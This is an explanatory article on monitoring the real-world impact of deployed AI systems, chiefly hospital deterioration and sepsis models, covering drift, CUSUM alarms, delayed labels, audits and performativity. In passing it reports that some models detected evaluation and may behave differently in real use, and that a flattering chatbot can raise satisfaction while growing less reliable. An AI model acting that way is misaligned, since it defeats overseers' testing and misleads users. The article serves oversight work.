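# Monitoring the Real-World Impact of Deployed AI Systems and Correcting Harm

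## What does it mean to monitor the impact of a deployed AI system?

Monitoring the impact of a deployed artificial intelligence (AI) system means repeatedly measuring, while the system is in use, what it produces, how people respond to it, and what then happens to those it affects. The purpose is to find problems early enough to correct them. The practice applies to hospital models that estimate which patients are getting worse, software that selects benefit claims for checking, and chatbots with millions of users.

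Monitoring the impact of a deployed AI model includes more than checking its accuracy. The model is part of a *socio-technical system*, in which people, rules, organisations and technology together produce the result. The same model can help patients in one hospital and change nothing in another that has fewer nurses or different habits.

### From an alert to a lasting difference

Staff at Stanford's hospital used a model from the health-records company Epic Systems to identify patients at risk of deteriorating. Every 15 minutes, it turned 31 measurements from each patient's electronic record into a score between 0 and 100, with higher scores indicating greater risk. The study protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, describes the intervention as the model, the means of getting its predictions to staff, and a routine for nurses and physicians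 to follow. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, a score of 65 triggered an alert to the patient's nurse and physician, who then held a structured huddle and worked through a checklist.

The score and the alert are the system's *output*. An *outcome* is what happens to the patient afterwards, such as a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or a recovery on the ward. *Impact* is the lasting difference the system made compared with its absence, such as patients alive a year later who would otherwise have died. The *AI intervention* is the combination of the alert, the huddle and the treatment they prompt.

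Whether patients benefit depends on the whole intervention, not just the model. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compares a model with a drug, which may cure, do nothing or poison depending on dose, schedule and patient. It cites reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools that reached clinical trials did no better than standard care.

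In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) evaluated the Stanford intervention in 9,938 patients, comparing those just above a threshold with those just below it. The intervention was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of an escalation in care, meaning a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiopulmonary arrest. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Deaths did not fall. Staff decide when to call the rapid response team, so some of the improvement may reflect changes in their decisions rather than in how ill the patients became.

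Even when a model predicts well, staff sometimes do not act on its predictions. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports a one-year Korean trial in which 2,906 ward admissions triggered an alert. Clinicians were free to ignore alerts, and they reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in only 1,409 of those admissions (48.4%). *Reliance* is how much people act on a system's output.

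Accurate alerts sometimes fail to improve patients' outcomes. An alert cannot save a patient if it comes too late or if no available treatment works. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* includes a 2013 randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The alerts were highly specific for death and for transfer to intensive care, but sending them to the nurse manager in real time did not change the rate of either. Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, have also failed to reduce deaths. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Clinicians who received alerts consulted kidney specialists more often, started dialysis more often and gave fewer of the painkillers that can harm kidneys. The injury progressed less often, but mortality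 was no lower.

An alert can also draw attention away from other patients. *Pneumonia severity scores in resource poor settings* (2014) warns that scores which mark many patients as high-risk will raise demand for oxygen, beds and staff, possibly at the expense of other essential services. The warning is not based on a measured effect, but a hospital that tracks only the patients who set off alerts would miss this harm if it occurred.

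The chain holds in some places. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest service for physicians, summarised a trial of CONCERN, a warning system based on nurses' charting. Researchers randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, and in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it.

The more useful intervention also doesn't always use the more accurate model. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared scores across 362,926 patient encounters and found that the Epic index, which Stanford used, did worse than NEWS, a score that a nurse can work out without a computer. At their high-risk thresholds, the median warning time was one hour for the Epic index and eight hours for NEWS. Stanford still saw fewer escalations with the Epic index, perhaps because of the huddle and the checklist. Nobody tested whether NEWS would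 have done even better with the same huddle.

### Monitoring, testing, auditing and evaluation

Four activities produce evidence about a system like this, and people often confuse them.

*Pre-deployment testing* happens before anyone depends on the system. The hospital runs the model on old records and compares each prediction with its *label*, the recorded true answer, which here is whether the patient deteriorated. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, give several reasons why this testing is not enough. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, generative models can respond differently to the same input, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

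*Monitoring* begins once the system is in use. Each week the hospital might track the number of alerts, the share that staff answered within an hour, transfers to intensive care, and deaths. It would watch for *drift*, a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that can make a model less accurate. It might also set a *trigger*, a condition chosen in advance that requires someone to investigate or act. For example, if staff answer fewer than half the alerts two weeks in a row, a named physician must find out why. The hospital would also record every *incident*, an event in which the system caused, contributed to, or nearly caused harm.

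An *audit* is an examination, usually by someone independent, of whether a system and the people running it meet a stated standard. The line between auditing and monitoring is unsettled, and practitioners whom Rao and colleagues consulted asked what the difference was. One workable answer is that whoever runs the system monitors it continuously, while an auditor examines it at intervals and can also inspect the monitoring, for instance by checking whether anyone read the weekly counts.

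*Impact evaluation* is the study of whether, how far and why an intervention caused the observed outcomes. In HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's manual on evaluation, monitoring means collecting data on whether an organisation did what it said it would do and how its measures of success are changing. Evaluators also estimate the *counterfactual*, which for the hospital is what would have happened to the same patients without the alert. *Attribution* means working out how much of a change the AI caused. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in 2025, excludes technical benchmark tests from its scope because, although they provide useful information about the system, robust evaluation of its effect on a public service needs broader evidence.

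A study by Winslow and colleagues, which appears in *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the gap between the two. A deterioration model ran for ten months without anyone receiving its alerts. After a two-month introduction, staff received them for another ten months. Mortality fell significantly among patients the model marked as medium- or high-risk, but it also fell among patients who set off no alert. Staff training, new routines or the project's attention to deteriorating patients could explain both declines. Monitoring only the alerted patients would have made the model look like the cause.

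The same caution applies to newer and larger reports. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reported on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals where the Epic index alerted rapid response teams. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, a drop of about 24% in the odds of death, or 18% after adjustment for risk. That adjustment accounts for differences in how sick the patients were, but it would not necessarily account for a training programme that started in the same month as the alerts.

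When analysts lack direct evidence of how a system's output leads to an outcome, they have to assume the links. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* (2026) examines whether intensive-care alerts are worth their cost. It uses the share of at-risk patients that a deployed model caught, 55.1%, and assumes that each correct alert led to earlier recognition and suitable action. It takes its figure for the resulting fall in deaths from research on specialist staffing and remote monitoring of intensive care units. The estimate of value therefore depends on a benefit that nobody had measured for the alerts themselves.

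### Two kinds of feedback loop

The phrase "feedback loop" has two meanings in this field. One is a *corrective loop*, a process people design that consists of measurement, judgement, action and a check that the action worked. Suppose the weekly counts show nurses answering fewer alerts. A senior nurse discovers that many of the alerts concern patients who are already under close review, and the hospital silences repeat alerts for them. To find out whether the change worked, somebody checks a month later whether nurses are responding again and whether any patient has collapsed without warning.

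*Performativity*, the effect of a model's predictions on the outcomes and data later used to judge or retrain it, can occur without anyone intending it. For example, when a model predicts that a hospital patient will deteriorate, its alert may lead a nurse to call a physician, and the patient may get treatment and never need intensive care. The record then contains a high-risk prediction with no deterioration after it, which looks exactly like a false alarm, so the model can appear worse when staff respond better.

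The two loops can become hard to separate, because a measurement that people use to correct a system starts to shape it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) examines AI "judges", models that grade the work of other models. It describes a hypothetical AI scribe whose note of a consultation omits the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A judge could easily miss this omission. In tests of eight judge designs, the judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed. If the team then keeps whichever version of the scribe scores highest, the omission may persist or spread while the scores improve. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want every change chosen this way to be tested separately, on cases not used in development and with assessors who cannot see the judge's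 scores.

### Acceptability, trustworthiness and impact

Whether a system does good is separate from whether it is acceptable or trustworthy. A system is *acceptable* if users and affected people consider its use tolerable and legitimate. It is *trustworthy* if it deserves trust, regardless of how people feel about it.

A chatbot can become more acceptable to its users while becoming less trustworthy. One that tells users what they want to hear, for example, can score higher on satisfaction while becoming less reliable (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, 2026). A company that tracked only satisfaction would mistake this decline for an improvement. The alerts in Bailey's trial, by contrast, were quite trustworthy as predictions but made no difference to patients. A system can also do good and still be unacceptable. CONCERN works from nurses' charting, and even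 on a ward where deaths were falling, nurses could object to software that searches their notes for patterns, or patients could object that nobody had told them about it.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who argue for independent certification of AI products, want evidence of positive outcomes to count as part of trustworthiness in high-stakes uses. This makes sense for a buyer, who cares about results, but combining the two under one term makes the fault harder to locate for someone trying to repair a system. For example, an accurate alert may deserve the nurses' trust and still save nobody because there are no intensive-care beds to send patients to, and retraining the model would not help.

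The answers affect one another. Nurses who resent an alert may ignore it, and then it cannot help. For this reason, evaluators who follow the British guidance consider public attitudes from the planning stage onwards.

### Origins and present state of the practice

Tests before release miss some problems with medicines, as they do with AI systems. Drug trials are often too small and too short to reveal rare or delayed harms, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. In 1964, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme for doctors to report suspected side effects.

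Software engineers developed their own approach to monitoring. Rao and colleagues recount that by 2008 the field was converging on DevOps, which combines software development with day-to-day operation and relies heavily on automated checks. MLOps later extended this approach to machine learning. These tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems require.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the fullest official survey of current practice, NIST AI 800-4 by Rao and colleagues, in March 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with federal staff and about 200 outside experts, including model developers, companies that deploy AI, independent evaluators and academics. The team also reviewed 87 papers published by June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme,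 and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. This produced six categories of monitoring, which the table applies to the hospital alert.

| Category | What it covers | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Do high scores still precede deterioration? |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Do alerts reach every ward promptly? |
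| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do nurses understand the alerts and act on them? |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Could someone tamper with the data behind the score? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Does the hospital use the model within the applicable rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | Do patients live longer, and do all groups benefit? |

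Rao and colleagues' central finding is that people agree monitoring is needed but lack proven ways to do it. The team describes best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary as "nascent". One workshop participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another did not know what the plan was once an anomaly turned up. Human factors, which in the hospital example cover what happens between the alert and the treatment, took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature. Rao and colleagues see this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

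To keep the task manageable, Rao and colleagues limited their survey to measuring an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They left out social indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. Large-scale impact is one of their six categories, but they define it through properties of the system, and they report that the field still lacks metrics for benefit to people. A hospital could monitor all six categories and still not know whether the alert had shifted nurses away from wards that do not use it, or whether the region's patients were any healthier.

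## How can a monitor tell that a system is getting worse?

A deployed model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the patients, equipment and habits around it change. The people monitoring it can detect this by comparing its present behaviour with a *baseline*, a measurement from a period when it worked acceptably. The comparison is straightforward if they soon learn whether each prediction was right. Often they learn this months later or never, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

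### Three kinds of drift

*Data drift* is a change in P(x), the distribution of the inputs x. A new scanner or a shift towards older patients can cause it. *Concept drift* is a change in P(y|x), the probability of the outcome y given those inputs. For example, fever with rapid breathing was weaker evidence of bacterial infection during the COVID-19 pandemic than before it, because many patients with those symptoms had the virus. A *pipeline fault* is a break in the path that carries data to the model. If a laboratory switches units or a feed of blood results stops, the model receives wrong or missing values even though the patients haven't changed.

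None of these changes proves harm. The model may handle older patients as well as younger ones, and the broken feed may carry a measurement that hardly affects the score. Even a less accurate model may go wrong mainly in cases where staff would have acted the same way without it. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for software that forecasts drug sales, therefore treats signs of drift as reasons to investigate. It also warns that the relation between inputs and sales can change even when the inputs stay steady.

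Alerts from one widely used model rose sharply when COVID-19 arrived. The model, sold by Epic, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that 9% of patients set off an alert on a given day three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case, and 21% did three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many.

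That count does not show whether the model had got worse. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and even a perfect model would have alerted for a larger share of them. The study did not measure the model's accuracy.

A change in a hospital's mix of patients can also lower accuracy, even when the software is working as designed. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research in which the same model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital that opened a cancer ward might see a similar decline.

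Statistical tests for changed inputs can be too sensitive. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a case from supply-chain forecasting in which every test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. The analysts had used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 100,000 records in each sample, a gap of about 0.7 percentage points is significant at the 1% level, but a change that small would make few models less accurate.

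The tests can also miss a real decline. *Label-Free Detection* points out that without labels, the only detectable drift is a change in the inputs. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated gradual drift and tracked it with several monitors that used no labels. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the monitors gave a reliable signal.

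### When labels arrive late or never

The same researchers also tested an alarm that did use labels and sounded when precision fell more than 5% below the baseline. It sounded soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, and later whenever they were delayed. Mental-health outcomes can take months or years to become clear, and with delays that long the alarm never sounded within the simulated period.

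Incomplete labels can be worse than late ones, because they can make a model look better than it is. *Phorecaster365* gives the example of a forecast that seems accurate only because some sales have not yet been recorded. A hospital makes the same mistake if it counts every patient still on the ward as someone who did not deteriorate.

While they wait for labels, monitoring staff can use four substitutes.

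| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input distributions | New equipment, different patients, missing or garbled data | A change in what the inputs mean |
| Prediction rates | A rise or fall in alerts or positive findings | More misses and more false alarms that cancel out |
| Agreement with experts | Cases where model and clinician diverge | Errors that both make |
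| Audits of random samples | The error rate itself, within a margin | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |

Input records are most useful when they are detailed enough to locate a fault. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, gives the example of a model that detects bleeding in the brain. When its results worsen, the records link the decline to a single scanner after a software upgrade. Tracing a fault this way requires a log of every case. The hospital platform described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) stores each input, output, time and model version, along with what the clinician did. Brady and colleagues also want hospitals to count the scans that the model never processed. When a scan fails to transfer, the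 patient goes without the check, and there is no wrong answer for anyone to find.

Agreement with experts works best as a measure of performance for findings that radiologists already report. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. Hospital staff then inspect the disagreements. The language model also makes errors. If it misread 5% of reports, a flawless imaging model would look about 95% accurate, and an update to the language model could look like drift in the imaging model. Brady and colleagues note that comparing predictions with reports does not work for risk scores, which only later events can confirm, or for measurements that people cannot easily repeat by hand.

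An audit avoids some of these problems because experts establish the right answer for each case in the sample. The sample has to be random, because staff who re-examine only the scans on which the radiologist and the model disagreed will not find a tumour that both missed. Brady and colleagues recommend re-evaluation at least once a year, and suggest another when the manufacturer issues a new version. Yearly audits cost little, but a model that starts failing soon after one may keep failing until the next, almost a year later.

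### The Epic sepsis model and the problem of the baseline

Someone who looks only for change will miss a model that was poor from the start. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 7% of those stays.

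The Michigan team measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while sending alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a patient who set off an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis.

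Much of the gap came from how sepsis cases were labeled. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well against such labels by picking up signs that staff already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use and discarded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, which he said wasn't clinically meaningful.

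*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external tests of the first version with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which pooled results for several Epic products, also found lower and more variable performance than the company had reported.

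In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in 227,091 encounters at four health systems, where its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. This improved on the old version, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 when run silently on the same patients.

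Most alerts were still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients above it had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

The test also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. Wong and colleagues add that alerts may have influenced the antibiotic orders and cultures that define sepsis in the records, a problem discussed in the next section.

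In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that difficulty by running the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores. Weekly checks found no drift across 198,494 encounters in less than six months. But the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. If a hospital switched definitions halfway through the year, its measured AUC could change by as much as 0.09 with no change in the model or the patients.

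### Setting an alarm

Once a hospital has a sound baseline and a fixed definition, it still has to decide how large an increase in the error rate should count as a warning, because the rate also varies by chance. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases on average and the hospital confirms 100 cases a week. The weekly miss rate will typically differ from 10% by about three percentage points. An alarm that sounds only when a single week reaches 20% would catch a sudden, large rise but could miss a slow one.

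A *cumulative-sum* (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses from week to week:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − baseline − slack)

Here x_t is this week's miss rate, S_(t−1) is last week's total, and the slack is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total cannot fall below zero, so a run of good weeks does not offset a later decline. With a baseline of 10%, a slack of 2 points and an alarm limit of 10, four weeks might go as follows.

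| Week | Miss rate | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0 + 12 − 10 − 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 15% | 0 + 15 − 10 − 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 16% | 3 + 16 − 10 − 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 17% | 7 + 17 − 10 − 2 | 12 |

The alarm sounds in week four, when the total passes 10, although no single week came near 20%.

With a limit of 5, the alarm would have sounded in week three, but a single unlucky week at 18% would also set it off. If the true miss rate stayed at 10%, a limit of 5 would produce more than one false alarm a year, and a limit of 10 about one every few years. A limit of 20 would make false alarms even rarer, but if the miss rate stayed at 17%, the alarm would not sound until week six. The choice depends on how much harm two more weeks of missed cases would do and how much staff time a false alarm would waste.

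Setting the slack involves a similar choice. With a slack of 2 points, a lasting rise from 10% to 11% might go unnoticed for many months. A slack that large is sensible if an extra point makes little difference to patients, but it is a mistake if each missed case will probably lead to a death.

The example works only if someone knows which cases the model missed. When labels are unavailable, a hospital can instead chart how often the model predicts a positive or agrees with clinicians, but an alarm then means only that this rate has changed.

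### Many measures and small groups

Hospitals rarely track just one measure. Suppose a dashboard tracks 50 independent measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day. The chance that none gives a false alarm that day is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so there is at least one false alarm on about 40% of days. Over a year, the dashboard would produce about 180 false alarms.

In practice, one odd batch of scans can disturb several measures at once. False alarms then fall on fewer days, but their average number stays the same. The hospital could bring the overall rate back to about 1% a day by allowing each measure only a 0.02% chance of a false alarm, but it would then take a larger or longer decline in a measure to trigger an alarm.

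Monitors need to check groups of patients separately because a model can fail one group while its average performance barely changes. But these checks add more measures, each based on less data. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the group recorded as multiracial or of another race had 2,268 encounters and 36 cases of sepsis under the definition that found the most cases. If the model missed about 10% of those 36, its true miss rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to over 20%.

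Estimating a miss rate of around 10% to within five percentage points takes about 138 confirmed cases. At the study's pace, it would take nearly two years to collect that many from this group, and a weekly check would have only one or two. Hospitals can collect data over longer periods or pool it with other hospitals, but a longer period delays the warning, and a pooled figure can hide a fault at one site.

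### The FAMOS study

A British project tried to combine several of these methods in one system, the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), a product of the company Newton's Tree. The system is federated, meaning that each hospital processes its own data and shares only summary results. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at two trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. The team ran 898 old chest X-rays at one site and 564 at the other through two commercial AI products, as if the patients had just arrived. Results reached the dashboard in an average of 20 seconds.

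The system looked for unusual inputs by turning each X-ray into a list of numbers and measuring how far it lay from the rest. It marked 78 of the 898 images at site 1 as outliers. That total is not much evidence of drift, because the team had set the threshold to mark somewhat under a tenth of the images. The outliers were still useful, because the team attributed 90% of them to real image quality problems, most often poor patient positioning, which staff can correct.

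For the AI's findings, the team used a *risk-adjusted* CUSUM chart, which allows for differences between patients. They first used early cases to estimate how often the AI should report each finding, given the patient's age and sex. Each new result then raised a running total if it was more likely under doubled odds than under unchanged odds, and lowered it if it was less likely. If the expected chance of a finding is 10%, a positive result adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. If the expected chance is 50%, a positive result adds only 0.29, because it is less surprising. The team used a matching chart to detect a halving of the odds. For each finding, they simulated 5,000 runs with nothing wrong and set the alarm limit so that about 5% of the runs gave a false alarm.

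Most findings stayed stable, but four charts signalled a change. One product reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two findings in the aorta less often. The other reported masses in the middle of the chest more often. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts and say that some signals may be due to chance. Eighty charts with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce four false signals on average. The study also did not measure either product's accuracy or introduce a known fault, so it cannot show how reliably the system would catch a real decline.

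The third measure was how often readers agreed with the AI. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's results on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement did not change at site 1 but rose at site 2, from about 70% to about 83% according to the fitted model, although no individual reader's agreement rate crossed the alarm limit.

The rise might reflect *automation bias*, a tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, or readers might have learned when the AI was right. Luis and colleagues could not tell which because they did not have a true answer for each X-ray. The sites also differed in that site 1 had experienced radiographers with time set aside, while site 2's readers were junior doctors who fitted the sessions around clinical and on-call work.

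In the Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, Haris Shuaib writes that one site showed higher automation bias, stating this more firmly than the published data support. Shuaib runs Newton's Tree and is also an author of the study. More plausibly, Shuaib says a hospital would want the system because complaints and incident reports often miss slow declines, and because vendors, clinicians and IT staff are often unsure who should be watching.

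The project also lost site 2's raw monitoring data, because the platform deleted such data after 30 days and the team tried to extract it too late. The results on inputs and AI findings therefore come from site 1 alone. In live use, the same loss could leave a hospital unable to investigate an alarm. FAMOS has shown that hospitals can run this kind of monitoring quickly without moving patients' images off site. It is still unknown whether the monitoring would protect patients, because the study took place outside live care and did not test any corrective action.

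### When no radiologist reads the X-ray

In most hospitals a radiologist still reads every scan and tends to catch individual AI errors before the report goes out. Under autonomous reporting, the AI classifies some X-rays as normal and no radiologist looks at them.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider letting AI report these X-rays without a human reader in Britain, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. British rules currently forbid this because a human operator must sign each report. Nash and colleagues point out that removing the human reader also removes the usual quality check, which compares discrepancies between readers. They don't expect reports of harm to replace that check, since staff report few problems with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists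 read a random selection of the X-rays the AI has labelled normal.

Such an audit can find few errors even when the AI misses many abnormal cases. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies. In a Russian study, the AI cleared about 315,000 X-rays, of which 290 were abnormal. In an Indian study, the AI cleared about 1,011,000, of which 1,011 were abnormal. An audit of cleared X-rays would find roughly one error per thousand in both. Yet the Russian system missed 0.1% of all abnormal X-rays, while the Indian system missed a third of them. The Indian error rate looked low only because very few of the X-rays were abnormal. Auditors therefore also need to know how many abnormal X-rays the AI caught.

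The Russian figures warrant some caution because they include no false positives and an abnormality rate of 45% for X-rays from the general population. The usual range given in the review is 1% to 20%.

Rare errors also require large audits. If the AI wrongly clears one X-ray in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no errors. If the error rate doubles, that chance is still 14%. Distinguishing the two rates with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 re-readings. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas performs 110,000 chest examinations a year and uses Oxipit's software to separate normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. If the AI cleared half of them, radiologists would have to re-read nearly a fifth of the cleared X-rays for an audit of that size. The clinic also uses a second Oxipit product for double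 reading. A second AI costs less than a radiologist, but it may overlook the same abnormalities, particularly if one company built both.

The people who re-read the X-rays also need an agreed standard, but Nash and colleagues found no consensus on what "normal" means. A chest X-ray that is unremarkable for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease might be alarming in a young adult. If the auditors and the manufacturer define "normal" differently, the audit will count disagreements over the definition as errors by the AI.

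In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, an accompanying system sets and monitors the cut-off at each site, and tracks daily performance signals and changes in the mammography equipment. These measures can reveal a faulty machine within days, but a missed cancer may not come to light until the next screening round or until the woman notices a lump. The evidence from before deployment is also indirect, because the company's headline study tested a different way of using the software, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

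## Why can a successful system look as if it is failing, and a harmful one look accurate?

The checks in the previous section compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes. But staff can change those outcomes by acting on the predictions, an effect called performativity. If they prevent an event the model predicted, the prediction looks like a false alarm. If they give a patient less care because the model predicts the patient will die, and the patient does die, the prediction looks right. A hospital therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model is helping or harming its patients.

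The same thing happens outside hospitals. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of navigation software that recommends the fastest road to so many drivers that the road jams. It also describes American school districts that give extra help to students they predict are unlikely to graduate. The districts want these predictions to turn out wrong, which makes it hard to check whether they were any good.

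### How a prevented event becomes a false alarm

Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. Without the treatment that the alert prompts, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the other 900 would deteriorate. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations.

| Measure | Without the alert's treatment | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
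| Sensitivity: share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Specificity: share of stable patients whom the model left unflagged | 890 of 950 (94%) | 890 of 970 (92%) |
| Negative predictive value: share of unflagged patients who stay stable | 890 of 900 (99%) | 890 of 900 (99%) |

The model is as good as before and 20 patients are better off, but its precision appears to have halved. Better treatment would lower the recorded precision further, and if staff prevented all 40 deteriorations, recorded precision and sensitivity would both be zero.

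In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) showed how large the effect can be. They altered the records behind a published hospital deterioration model as if some untreated patients had been treated because the model flagged them, and the treatment had prevented some of the recorded deteriorations. The model's AUC was 0.86 on the original records. It fell as low as 0.24 as the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective, even though the model's predictions did not change.

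An AUC of 0.24 is far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It is this low because staff rescue the patients with high scores, so those who still deteriorate mostly had low scores. A hospital that judged the model by this figure alone might switch it off even though it was helping staff prevent most of the harm it predicted.

### Recovering the true precision

Ansari and colleagues call such treatments *confounding medical interventions*. To correct for these interventions, they estimate how many events the model prevented and add those events back.

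Let A stand for an alert, D for a recorded deterioration, and D₀ for a deterioration that would have happened without the model. The model's causal effect, CE(M), is the change it makes to the share of all patients who deteriorate. In the example, 3% of patients deteriorate with the model and 5% would have without it, so CE(M) is −0.02.

The recorded rate combines flagged and unflagged patients:

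P(D) = P(D|A) × P(A) + P(D|no A) × P(no A)

The rate without the model combines them in the same way:

P(D₀) = P(D₀|A) × P(A) + P(D₀|no A) × P(no A)

If the model affects care only through its alerts, unflagged patients fare the same with or without it, and the last term is identical in both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves CE(M) on one side and a difference among flagged patients on the other. Rearranging gives the correction:

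true precision = P(D|A) − CE(M)/P(A)

With the example's figures, this is 0.20 − (−0.02/0.10), or 40%.

The formula for sensitivity also replaces the recorded rate of deterioration with the rate without the model:

true sensitivity = 1 − P(D|no A) × P(no A) / (P(D) − CE(M))

Here 1% of all patients go unflagged and deteriorate, and 5% of all patients would have deteriorated without the model, so the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 0.01/0.05, or 80%. Negative predictive value needs no correction because it concerns only unflagged patients, whose care the alerts did not change.

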